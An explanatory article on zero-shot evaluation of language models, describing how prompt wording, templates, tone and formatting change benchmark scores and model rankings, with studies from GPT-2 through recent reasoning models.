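# Zero-shot evaluation of language models: how prompt wording changes the result and why several prompts are used per task

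## How a language model is tested without labelled examples

Zero-shot evaluation tests a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on a task without giving it solved examples or training it on that task. An evaluator describes the task in ordinary words, adds a question, and compares the model's answer with a reference answer. Researchers run these tests on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to compare models on tasks such as translation, reading comprehension and logical inference.

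The evaluator chooses how to word the request, and a different wording can give the same model a different score on the same questions. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. Some of them write several requests for each task and report results over the whole set because they consider this fairer to the model than using a single request.

### Tasks as text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one; GPT-2, a model that OpenAI announced in 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Multiplying the next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole text. For a text x that consists of the tokens s₁ to sₙ,

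p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given". An evaluator can use this in two ways. The model can write, by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating. Or the evaluator can supply a finished continuation and compute how probable it is under the model.

The formula has no term for the task. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) explained how to specify one in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper on GPT-2. A system for one task estimates p(output | input). A system for many tasks has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the same English sentence could call for a French translation, a summary or a judgement of its grammar. Engineers had often built the task into the system's architecture. Radford and colleagues took up an earlier idea and put the task into the text, so that a translation example becomes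 a single sequence made up of the words "translate to french", the English text and then the French text. The task description is then part of the text on which the output's probability depends. Changing any of its wording may change that probability, even where a human reader would see no difference in meaning.

An evaluator can write a task as unfinished text ("The French word for cheese is") or as a request ("Translate 'cheese' into French"). A model trained only to predict the next token on web pages continues the text in both cases, so the request works to the extent that answers tended to follow similar requests on those pages.

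### Fine-tuning, few-shot and zero-shot

Before prompting became common, researchers usually adapted a model to each task by fine-tuning. They collected solved examples, adjusted the model's weights until its outputs matched the solutions, and tested it on examples they had held back. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reported that fine-tuning required thousands or tens of thousands of examples per task. Radford and colleagues had argued that fine-tuning produced narrowly specialized models, and that researchers could not keep creating datasets at the rate a general system would need.

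Few-shot testing leaves the weights alone. The evaluator puts a handful of solved examples into the prompt, the full text that the model receives, and the unsolved question comes last. Zero-shot testing drops the examples as well. A figure from the GPT-3 paper, which *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reprints, has this as its zero-shot prompt:

```
Translate English to French:
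cheese =>
```

The few-shot version is the same two lines with three solved pairs between them, the first being "sea otter => loutre de mer".

Solved examples show a model both the task and what an acceptable answer looks like. When Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on factual questions, they put sample question-and-answer pairs first so that the model would pick up the short style of the reference answers. A model can miss a requirement that goes unstated. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-2 got 52.66% right, and most of its errors were words that could have continued the passage but could not have ended the sentence. Radford and colleagues then added a filter that blocked very common function words, which roughly enforced the missing requirement. This better specification of the task raised the same model's accuracy to 63.24%.

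In a zero-shot test, the model has to infer the task from the prompt's wording alone. Nayak, Sharma and colleagues (2022) noted in *PromptSource*, a paper on software for writing prompts, that prompting choices affect a model's predictions most in the zero-shot setting.

In a zero-shot test, the model sees no labelled examples, but the evaluator still needs labels to compute a score. A label is the correct answer to a test question, and the evaluator keeps it out of the prompt. Labels can still influence the result through the evaluator's choices. Someone who tries five wordings on labelled questions and keeps the best has used the labels to tune the prompt, even though the model never received them. For that reason, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports the median score over all its prompts for a dataset instead of selecting prompts by their scores.

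"Zero-shot" can mean either that a model had no training specific to the task or that its prompt contains no solved examples. In computer vision, the term originally meant recognising categories that were missing from the training data. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, used it for a model that was not trained on data specific to any of the test tasks and was only evaluated on them as a final test. Under that definition, a prompt with solved examples could still count as zero-shot, and the GPT-2 paper included some such prompts. The GPT-3 paper defined the term by the number of demonstrations in the prompt, which became the usual meaning.

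A prompt is easy to check for examples, but the training data is harder to check, since a large collection of web pages is likely to contain some tasks with their answers. Webson and colleagues pointed to websites that list trivia questions and answers, which amount to training data for a trivia test. Radford and colleagues measured the overlap for GPT-2 by searching for eight-word sequences that appeared in both its training text and common test sets. The overlap ranged from 1% to 6% and averaged 3.2%. For one reading comprehension test, about 15% of the news articles were already in the training text, and GPT-2 scored about three points higher on those. The effect on overall results was small. Outsiders cannot repeat this check for many later models because the developers do not publish the training data. For those models, "zero-shot" is best read as a description of the prompt.

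### From GPT-2 to chat models

OpenAI trained GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from about eight million web pages. Radford and colleagues suspected that a large enough model would learn tasks as a by-product, because web text contains many examples of people performing them. Their paper reproduces passages from the training text in which a writer quotes a French phrase and then gives the English, so that predicting the English well requires translating the French.

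To get GPT-2 to perform a task, "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" used a cue that precedes that kind of text in ordinary writing. For summaries, the cue was "TL;DR:" (too long; didn't read), which internet users put before a short version of a long post. The cue was added after a news article, GPT-2 generated 100 tokens, and the first three sentences were used as the summary. On ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, GPT-2 averaged 21.40 with the cue and 15.03 without it. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 20.98, so even with the cue GPT-2 was barely better than random selection. But the cue raised GPT-2's score by more than six points, probably because it changed the kind of text the model produced.

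GPT-2 did better on reading comprehension. The prompt contained a document, the conversation about it so far, and the cue "A:" at the end. GPT-2 scored 55 on F1, another overlap measure, on which people score 89. This matched or beat three of the four baseline systems, all of which had trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs that GPT-2 never used. For translation, the prompt included example pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence", so this would later be called a few-shot test. GPT-2 did poorly, scoring 5 on BLEU, a measure of agreement with reference translations, from English to French and 11.5 from French to English.

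GPT-3 followed in 2020 with up to 175 billion parameters, and its paper systematically compared zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot scores across dozens of datasets. The paper reported a single prompt for each dataset and no measure of how much the result depended on that prompt. This was a serious omission, because when Webson and colleagues later tried ten prompts on one of those datasets, GPT-3 scored close to chance with nine of them.

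Webson and colleagues belonged to BigScience, an open research project with hundreds of members, and they responded to the problem by changing the training. They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter model on a large mixture of datasets, each rewritten as plain-language requests in several wordings. Training a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it follows new ones, is now known as instruction tuning. They kept four kinds of task out of the training and tested the resulting model, T0, on those. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets while being about sixteen times smaller, and it beat the same model without instruction tuning on all 11. The meaning of "zero-shot" had changed again, because T0 had seen a vast number of solved examples of other kinds of task, in prompt form, but none of the kinds in the test.

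Even a model trained on instructions did not always do better with them. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible ending to a short description, which is close to what a language model does anyway. T0's median accuracy there was 33.65% with instructions in the prompt and 57.93% once Webson and colleagues removed them. Removing them made no real difference on Winogrande, a test of resolving ambiguous references. Orlanski (2022), in *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting*, tested a smaller version of T0 on eight datasets, most of them about inference or word meaning, and the bare data without an instruction never gave the best result. Instructions probably matter more for such tasks because two sentences side by side don't show what should come next, as an unfinished story does.

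Chat models extend instruction tuning with training on conversations and on human ratings of answers. An evaluator normally gives a chat model a request rather than a text to continue. The software wraps the request in a fixed layout that marks it as the user's turn, and it may first add a system prompt, an instruction that applies to the whole conversation. The model receives these additions along with the request. Evaluators of GPT-3 did not have to account for either one.

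### One item, two templates

A test set can contain several thousand items, so evaluators write a template, a text with gaps, and a program fills the gaps from each item in turn. One task that can be tested this way is natural language inference, which involves taking one sentence, the premise, as true and deciding whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is then true (entailment), false (contradiction) or undetermined (neutral). Webson and colleagues kept this task and three others out of T0's training. They reasoned that most people can do natural language inference without being taught, so a model might be able to as well.

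An invented item could look like this:

- Premise: Two children are eating ice cream on a bench.
- Hypothesis: The children are siblings.
- Label: neutral

Webson and colleagues give this input template for such items:

```
If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?
```

A second, much shorter template produces the expected answer. It looks up the item's label in a list of answer words, which here reads "yes" for entailment, "maybe" for neutral and "no" for contradiction. The correct answer to the invented item is therefore "maybe". Filling the gaps in the input template literally gives the prompt

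```
If Two children are eating ice cream on a bench. is true, is it also true that The children are siblings.?
```

with capitals and full stops stranded in the middle of the sentence. The template language that Nayak and colleagues describe has functions for manipulating text, and an author who uses them to tidy the fields gets

```
If two children are eating ice cream on a bench is true, is it also true that the children are siblings?
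```

Two prompts can contain the same instruction, word for word, and still give the model different strings of tokens. Published scores rarely come with enough detail to show which prompt the evaluator used.

Neither version tells the model that "maybe" is an option. A person might well reply "not necessarily", which is correct and is not on the list. A template in the style of the GPT-3 paper's prompts for inference datasets avoids this by naming the options:

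```
{Premise}
question: {Hypothesis} true, false, or neither?
answer:
```

For the same item it yields

```
Two children are eating ice cream on a bench.
question: The children are siblings. true, false, or neither?
answer:
```

and the correct answer is now "neither". The item and its label have stayed as they were. The instruction, the layout, the answer words and the cue at the end have all changed, so if a model does better with one template than with the other, the comparison cannot tell an evaluator which change was responsible. Finding that out means varying one part at a time.

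| Part of the prompt | In the first template | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "is it also true that" | "does it follow that" |
| Order | premise, then hypothesis | hypothesis, then premise |
| Layout | one running sentence | separate lines headed "Premise:" and "Hypothesis:" |
| Answer words | yes, maybe, no | true, neither, false; or the letters A, B, C |
| Output request | none | "Answer with one word." |
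| System prompt | none | "You are a careful assistant." |

A paraphrase rewords the instruction, while a format change alters only the layout, punctuation, spacing or answer labels. The distinction is useful because a paraphrase can shift the meaning slightly, which may make a different answer reasonable, whereas an extra line break gives no reason for the answer to change.

The list of possible answers is part of the instruction, and there is some evidence that including it helps. Nayak and colleagues saw in early experiments that prompts without a list of valid answers tended to do worse. Orlanski ranked 95 prompts by accuracy on each of the eight datasets, with 1 as the best rank. Prompts that listed the choices had a median rank of about 33, compared with about 52 for prompts that left them out. Ranks also varied more among the prompts that listed the choices, so including a list did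 not guarantee a good prompt. Orlanski's model had 3 billion parameters, which makes the finding a weak guide to current systems.

An evaluator can get a model's answer to a prompt in two ways. In rank classification, the evaluator computes the model's probability for each answer word and counts the most probable one as the answer. Alternatively, the evaluator lets the model write freely and then finds the answer in its text, using either fixed rules (answer extraction) or a second language model as the judge.

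### The Public Pool of Prompts

The BigScience researchers needed several templates for each of T0's datasets and asked other people to write them. They built PromptSource, a program in which an author picks a dataset, types a template and immediately sees it filled with real items. They then put out an open call, which produced the Public Pool of Prompts, or P3. Webson and colleagues counted 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, an average of 11.7 per dataset, from 36 contributors at 24 institutions in eight countries. Each of these "prompts" is a template that produces a separate prompt for every item in its dataset. Nayak and colleagues reported 2,052 prompts, 170 datasets and almost 50 contributors as of January 2022.

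The rules for writing prompts were deliberately loose. Webson and colleagues wanted a model that could handle any reasonable wording, and they believed nobody yet knew what made a prompt effective, so they encouraged contributors to vary the style, from formal to inventive, and the order of the parts. Nayak and colleagues asked for five to ten templates per dataset, or more. In one template for a dataset of paired questions from Quora, the writer poses as a site administrator who wants to know whether two posts can be merged.

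The firm requirements concerned clarity. A prompt had to be grammatical, written in natural language, not code, and understandable to a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task. Webson and colleagues also removed prompts that relied on counting or on numbered positions. Where a dataset marks an answer by its position in a passage, the model should copy out the words instead. The expected output could contain only the answer, so an opening such as "The answer is" had to move into the input. Another contributor reviewed every template before it entered the collection.

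These rules ensure that people can understand the prompts in P3, which makes it a reasonable source of prompts for a test. However, the rules do not ensure that the prompts are representative of how people make requests of a model, since the contributors answered a call in the research community, wrote only in English, and knew that their prompts would be used for training.

A template in the collection can include a condition, and the program skips any item for which the condition leaves the text empty. Two templates for the same dataset may therefore cover different items, and a gap between their scores may be partly due to that difference.

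The other, more consequential feature is that contributors could reverse a task. For example, a template could ask for an article given its summary, or for a plausible question given the answer. Contributors had to record whether each template posed the original task. Nayak and colleagues counted an average of 7.6 templates per dataset or part of a dataset, of which 5.6 posed the original task. Webson and colleagues used the reversed tasks in training to add variety, but left them out of the evaluation because the scores would not be comparable with the metrics and baselines published for the original datasets. Including them would also confuse measurements of prompt sensitivity, because writing a question is a different skill from answering one, and a difference in scores between the two would not be a reaction to wording.

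## What rewording the instruction does to scores and rankings

### GPT-3 with ten templates

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper reported zero-shot accuracy of 63.5% on RTE. RTE is a set of natural language inference items with two labels, entailment and no entailment, so guessing gets about half right. In 2021 Webson and colleagues ran GPT-3 on RTE again, with the ten templates they were using to test T0. The template that matched the one printed in OpenAI's paper gave 58.8%. The other nine all scored near chance, with a median of 52.96% and an interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the results) of 1.28 points.

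The scores of 63.5% and 58.8% came from the same template, so the drop between them can't be due to rewording. It may be due to a difference in the model. OpenAI did not disclose which model in its paper matched each model it sold, and Webson and colleagues relied on an outside estimate that theirs was the 175-billion-parameter version. The further drop to about 53% is due to the template, since nothing else changed. Webson and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had tuned its prompt by hand against scores on the same data. If so, 63.5% was closer to GPT-3's best score than to its usual one, and people who wrote their own prompt should have expected a score close to random guessing.

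T0's scores on RTE probably varied less across prompts than GPT-3's, but on HellaSwag T0 did far better without instructions than with them. Its median HellaSwag score with instructions was less than nine points above the 25% expected from guessing among four endings. An evaluator who had tried only templates with instructions would have concluded that T0 could barely do the task.

Webson and colleagues also tested whether training on more wordings makes a model less sensitive to them. They trained one version of T0 with a single template per dataset and another with an average of 5.7. The version trained on more templates had a higher median score on 8 of 11 held-out datasets and a narrower interquartile range on 7. Adding templates that reversed the task, for an average of 8.03 per dataset, raised the median on 9 datasets and narrowed the range on 8. Adding more datasets also raised the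 medians but did not reliably narrow the range, in part because some templates kept scoring poorly while others improved. More varied training therefore helped somewhat, which is one reason to expect later models, trained on a much wider range of requests, to be less sensitive to wording.

### Changing a single word

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks and collected about 6.5 million scored answers. Sixteen were open, instruction-tuned models with 80 million to 15 billion parameters, including T0, Alpaca, Vicuna and five sizes of Google's Flan-T5. The other four, OpenAI's davinci (the base GPT-3 model), text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, were given a smaller version of the test.

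Mizrahi and colleagues took tasks from three benchmarks. LMentry contains very simple language tasks, such as writing a word without the letter "l", and they used the ten on which models had done worst. They added 14 tasks from BIG-bench Lite and 15 from BIG-bench Hard, two selections from a large collection of reasoning and knowledge tests. For LMentry and BIG-bench Hard, a language model wrote the paraphrases and people checked them, which left an average of 240 valid templates per LMentry task and 175 per BIG-bench Hard task. The researchers tested each template on 100 items. The BIG-bench Hard prompts also included an example of the answer format, so that part of the experiment was not strictly zero-shot.

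Some of the largest differences came from replacing one word or one punctuation mark. The same edit could help one model and hurt another:

| Edit to the template | A model that gained | A model that lost |
|---|---|---|
| "contain" → "have" | Flan-T5-XXL: 62% to 88% | Falcon-Instruct 7B: 81% to 19% |
| "excludes" → "lacks" | Flan-T5-XL: 19% to 81% | Flan-T5-large: 54% to 12% |
| "omits" → "lacks" | Flan-T5-XL: 54% to 81% | UltraLM 13B: 62% to 19% |
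| "Which word" → "What word" | text-davinci-002: 73% to 82% | text-davinci-003: 60% to 15% |
| final full stop → colon | Nous-Hermes 13B: 4% to 65% | Alpaca 13B: 61% to 19% (on a different task) |

The first three edits change requests for a word without a given letter, and "Which" and "What" begin a question about rhymes. A person would read both versions of each template the same way. Flan-T5-large and Flan-T5-XL come from the same family and differ mainly in size, yet "lacks" was much worse than "excludes" for one and much better for the other. An evaluator could not have predicted this reversal from the wording.

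Mizrahi and colleagues picked these extreme cases to show how much a tiny edit can do. They also averaged the effect of each common edit over all the template pairs that differed by it. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" changed the scores of 12 of the 16 open models by less than 10 points on average, but Flan-T5-large lost 28 points and Flan-T5-XL gained 46. Most small edits had little effect on most models, but the effect was occasionally very large.

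Some scores are too low to be explained by a lack of knowledge. In one LMentry task, the model has to pick which of two words rhymes with a third, so guessing would get half the items right. The model text-davinci-002 scored 8% with a comma before the two options and 85% with a colon. At 8%, it was probably not choosing between the two words. It may have named another rhyme or written its answer in a form that the scoring program rejected. Scores this far below chance are a reason to read the outputs before concluding that a model lacks a skill.

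### Official templates and typical ones

A benchmark usually comes with one official template per task. Mizrahi and colleagues compared the scores from these templates with the average score over all paraphrases, for four OpenAI models on ten LMentry tasks. They estimated that average by drawing a random paraphrase for every item, scoring the whole set, and repeating this 20 times. The official template scored higher than the estimated average in 29 of 40 cases (72.5%). For davinci, it scored 21 points higher on average.

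The benchmark's templates were not the best available. A search through the paraphrases found wordings that took text-davinci-002 above 90% on eight of the ten tasks. Anyone with the labels and the patience to search could therefore have beaten the benchmark score, although people who simply phrased the request in their own way would usually have fallen short of it.

The open models varied more. On seven of the ten tasks, Alpaca 13B scored more than one standard deviation higher with the official template than it did on average across the paraphrases. Flan-T5-XXL scored 3.77 standard deviations below its own average on one task. Such a gap could arise if the official wording was in a model's training data. Mizrahi and colleagues checked this on BIG-bench Lite, using 7 to 12 templates per task that people wrote after the models were trained, and the models were sensitive to those as well.

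Rewording the instruction typically seems to have a smaller effect in a broader sample of tasks. In *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) applied 26 kinds of linguistic change to the instructions of 120 tasks and tested five open chat models from 2023 and 2024. The median gain from a paraphrase was 1.16% and the median loss was 0.87%. Their prompts included three to six solved examples, which may have made the models less sensitive to wording, so the figures don't transfer directly to zero-shot tests.

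Wahle and colleagues found that smaller models were generally more sensitive to prompt wording. Adjusting the wording could improve LLaMA 3's performance by a median of 5.5% in its 8-billion-parameter version and 2.8% in its 70-billion version. But the largest of the five models, Command R+ with 104 billion parameters, was the most sensitive. Changes of word form, such as a different modal verb, improved its summaries by 23.6% and made those of LLaMA 3 8B worse by 16.4%.

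### How rankings change

Rewording an instruction often changes some models' scores more than others, which can change how the models rank. On an LMentry task about homophones (words that sound alike), GPT-3.5-Turbo was the best of the four OpenAI models with one template and the worst with another. On a BIG-bench Hard task, the largest T0 model ranked first of 11 models with one paraphrase and ninth with another.

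Mizrahi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's W, a statistic for how far several judges agree on an order. Here each template is a judge that ranks the models by their scores. With m templates and n models, let Rᵢ be the sum of the ranks that model i receives and R̄ the mean of those sums. Then

W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² ÷ (m² × (n³ − n))

W is 1 if every template ranks the models in the same order, and 0 if every model has the same rank sum, which means that no model ranks higher than another on average across the templates.

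Suppose three models take a test with three templates, with these invented accuracies and the rank in brackets:

| Model | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% (1) | 74% (1) | 70% (2) | 4 |
| B | 72% (2) | 61% (3) | 75% (1) | 6 |
| C | 65% (3) | 66% (2) | 58% (3) | 8 |

The mean rank sum is 6, so the deviations are −2, 0 and 2, and their squares add up to 8. The numerator is 12 × 8 = 96. The denominator is 3² × (3³ − 3) = 9 × 24 = 216. W is therefore 96 ÷ 216, or about 0.44. If all three templates had produced the ranking A, B, C, the rank sums would have been 3, 6 and 9, the squared deviations would have added up to 18, and W would have been 216 ÷ 216 = 1.

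When there are many templates, W nearly equals the average rank correlation between pairs of them. A value of 0.27 over 240 templates therefore means that the ranking under one template is a poor guide to the ranking under another.

W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the ten LMentry tasks, from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard, and from 0.32 to 0.91 on BIG-bench Lite. Mizrahi and colleagues labeled agreement weak on 15 of the 39 tasks, medium on 19 and strong on 5. All ten LMentry tasks were in the weak group. They were the hardest LMentry tasks for these models, so they probably overstate how unstable rankings are in general.

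W ignores the size of the gaps between models. Two models that differ by a tenth of a point can swap places and lower W, even though the difference is too small to matter. Conversely, a group that mixes an 80-million-parameter model with several of 11 billion or more will keep some of its order with almost any template. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore added a significance test and found that the choice of template made a statistically significant difference on 21 of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases. Their p-values for BIG-bench Lite show the same for 7 of its 14 tasks, which had fewer templates, making differences harder to detect.

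They also looked for the two templates that disagreed most on each task. On 15 of the 25 tasks, those two templates ranked the models in orders closer to opposite than to matching. This exaggerates the overall disagreement, because a task with 175 templates has more than 15,000 pairs, and the worst pair will look bad even if most agree fairly well. W is the better summary because it uses every pair.

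### "Let's think step by step"

A paraphrase is meant to keep the task the same, but some added phrases change what the model writes before it answers. The best known is "Let's think step by step". In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) put this phrase before the answer in a zero-shot prompt, so that the model wrote out intermediate steps first. This is called zero-shot chain of thought. Earlier work had obtained these steps by including worked solutions in the prompt.

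Kojima and colleagues used the same template for every task, and accuracy rose significantly on arithmetic word problems, on symbolic puzzles such as tracking whether a coin ends up heads, and on logical tasks such as working out dates. The models already had the ability, but a test without that wording would not have shown it. This is a strong reason to put effort into elicitation, the work an evaluator does to get a model to show what it can do.

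How much a model gains from reasoning before it answers depends heavily on the task. *To CoT or not to CoT?* analyzed more than 100 papers, ran new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, and found large benefits mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, answering directly was almost as accurate as reasoning first, unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

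The phrase "think step by step" has lost most of its value for reasoning models. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to produce a chain of thought before every answer, whether or not the prompt asks for one. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 2* that asking reasoning models to think step by step brought only marginal gains and made them take 20% to 80% longer. A newsletter article, *Prompt Engineering, Summer 2026* (2026), gives the gains in that report as 2.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini. Models without built-in reasoning still improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable.

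The phrase may hurt performance on some tasks. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, cites work in which chain-of-thought prompts significantly lowered reasoning models' performance on cognitive psychology tasks. The guide still recommends telling a reasoning model to think hard, because some models control how long they think and sometimes stop too early. That advice is based on its authors' experience with a few conversations, not a controlled test.

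### Reasoning models on the LSAT

The exact wording of a prompt might matter less if a model reasons at length before answering. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with three prompts. The minimal prompt only identified the question as an LSAT question and asked for the answer. The structured prompt told the model that it was an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and gave it a method for eliminating wrong choices. The constrained prompt allowed only the letter of the answer.

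On 1,037 questions from ten past tests, accuracy was as follows:

| Model | Minimal | Structured | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% |
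| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |

None of the eight models showed a significant overall difference between the conditions. The test may have been too weak to find one, so Ku also ran equivalence tests to check whether the data ruled out a gap of more than two points. The data ruled out such a gap in all nine comparisons for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, but in none for the two small distilled models, which DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The small models' answers are too erratic to tell whether their scores are as steady across conditions as those of the large models.

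Ku's results show how easily noise in a small test set can be mistaken for prompt sensitivity. On the 77 questions of the April 2025 LSAT, DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B scored 53.2% with the minimal prompt and 70.1% with the letter-only prompt, a statistically significant difference of almost 17 points. On Ku's larger set of 1,037 questions, the difference was half a point. When Ku asked the model each of those 1,037 questions five times with the same prompt, it gave the same answer all five times on only 44.6% of them.

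The result for the large models is solid for the LSAT, but Ku varied only the persona, the method and the answer format. Ku did not paraphrase the instruction as Mizrahi and colleagues did, so these conditions don't show what would happen if "excludes" became "lacks". The scores are also close to 100%, which leaves few wrong answers for a prompt to correct. A bad prompt could still have lowered them, but none of the three did.

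The experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of a generally stronger model, because Ku did not compare prompts with reasoning turned off. Reasoning before the reply would explain why asking for only a letter did not lower scores, since the model had already worked through the question. Turning reasoning off also lowered GPT-5's score by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4's by 2.5, far more than any change of prompt did.

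### Polite and rude prompts

Researchers can change a prompt's tone without changing the question. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions, adding prefixes at five levels of politeness. Accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8% for very polite prompts ("Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?") to 84.8% for very rude ones ("Hey gofer, figure this out"). Quiroz-Gutierrez reported the result in Fortune in November 2026, under the headline "Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy". Most users can no longer get GPT-4o.

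A four-point gap on 50 questions is a difference of two questions. Dobariya and Kumar ran each condition ten times and found the difference highly significant, but their test compared runs that all used the same questions. It therefore shows that the gap was stable for those 50 questions and gives little reason to expect the same gap on others.

Dobariya and Kumar repeated the test in February 2026, nine months before the headline appeared, and the gap was gone. In *Mind Your Tone* (2026), they report that GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite prompts and 82.6% with very rude ones. Neutral prompts, which had been in the middle in 2025, did worst at 80.4%.

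Larger tests don't favour rudeness either. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), Cai, Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout 1,446 exam questions in six subjects and compared results on the same questions across tones. Very rude prompts lowered accuracy for GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout in some humanities subjects, but hardly changed it for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When Cai and colleagues pooled the subjects within each field, most differences were no longer significant. But an average can hide effects that cancel out. In *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues found that politeness helped on some questions and hurt on others, with no way to tell in advance which.

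Dobariya and Kumar also ran a larger test of their own, with 570 MMLU questions, four models and two extra tones, flattery and threats. Two months later Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, tested the same four models on a 570-question MMLU set with a system prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy over seven tones:

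| Model | May 2026 paper | July 2026 paper, with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3% (threat) to 81.3% (neutral) | 87.8% (neutral) to 89.0% (rude) |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.2% (threat) to 82.4% (neutral) | 86.2% (polite) to 87.0% (very rude) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% (neutral) to 90.7% (threat) | 87.7% (rude) to 90.1% (neutral) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% (flattery) to 73.0% (polite) | 85.3% (rude) to 88.3% (neutral) |

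No tone was best for every model. In the May paper, threats produced GPT-5-nano's worst score and Gemini 2.5 Flash's best. The two smallest and cheapest models had the large differences between tones in that paper, 11 and 12 points, and both differences shrank to three points or less in the July paper. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the difference grew slightly. Asking for reasoning may have reduced the large differences, but the two papers used different prefixes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

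The July prefixes also differed in what they asked the model to do. The rude one told it not to "give any extra text", the polite one asked it to evaluate the question carefully, and the neutral one asked for a single letter. A model that wrote less after the rude prefix may have been following that instruction rather than responding to the tone. This matters for Kumar and Dobariya's main finding, that tone changes the length of the response, and so its cost, by up to 44.3%. That figure comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which averaged 1,222 tokens after the neutral prefix and 2,195 after the polite one. The same model wrote 35% more after the rude prefix than after the neutral one, although Kumar told Fortune that rude and urgent language produces shorter responses.

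### Models released since mid-2026

The LSAT and tone experiments used questions with one right answer. Wording can matter more in open-ended requests, where it still strongly affects the newest models. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, to describe a creature from an alien planet. Three other language models judged each description on a scale from 0 to 10 by counting how many of ten biological features, such as symmetry or means of movement, differed from what is usual on Earth.

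Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen then replaced the basic request with five handwritten paraphrases. A model's score typically differed by 1.21 points between two wordings. GPT-6 Astra averaged 2.13 when the prompt asked what the creature looks like and how it lives, and 5.07 when it said the creature had evolved on another planet. Claude Opus 5.5 ranged from 3.80 to 6.57. The researchers had decided in advance to treat two wordings as interchangeable if their rankings correlated at 0.9 or more and scores differed by no more than one point on average. Only one of the 15 pairs met both conditions.

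Part of this is noise, because each model wrote only ten descriptions per paraphrase, and descriptions from one model with one prompt vary enough to give those averages a standard error of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 points. The models also responded sensibly to a change in meaning. One paraphrase replaced "creature" with "organism", which also covers plants and microbes, and all ten models scored higher with it than with the original request. A person given that prompt might well have strayed further from animals too.

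The rankings were steadier than the scores. The median correlation between the rankings from two wordings was 0.75, close to what Mizrahi and colleagues found on BIG-bench Hard and well above what they found on LMentry. Ministral 3 14B came first with four of the six wordings and Mistral Large 4 with the other two. The order depended much more on the prompt in the middle of the table, where Qwen3.8 27B was fourth of the ten models with the original request and ninth with one of its paraphrases.

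## What layout, answer labels and typing errors do to scores

A model's score can also change when an evaluator only adds a space or puts a heading in capitals. It can change with the order of the options in a multiple-choice question, the letters in front of them, and spelling mistakes in the text.

### FormatSpread

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduces FormatSpread, a program that estimates a model's spread (its best score minus its worst) over many prompt formats for the same task.

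The program starts from a grammar, a set of rules for building formats. A simple format has two fields:

```
Passage: {text}
Answer: {text}
```

Each field consists of a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (a colon and a space) and a gap for the item's text. Another string, here a line break, joins the fields. For multiple-choice tasks, the grammar also covers how the options are numbered, such as (A), [A] or Roman numerals. Sclar and colleagues listed values for each part that people typically write. They also ruled out unnatural combinations, such as a line break after "Input:" when only a space separates the input from the output. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and their descriptors differ at most in capitalization.

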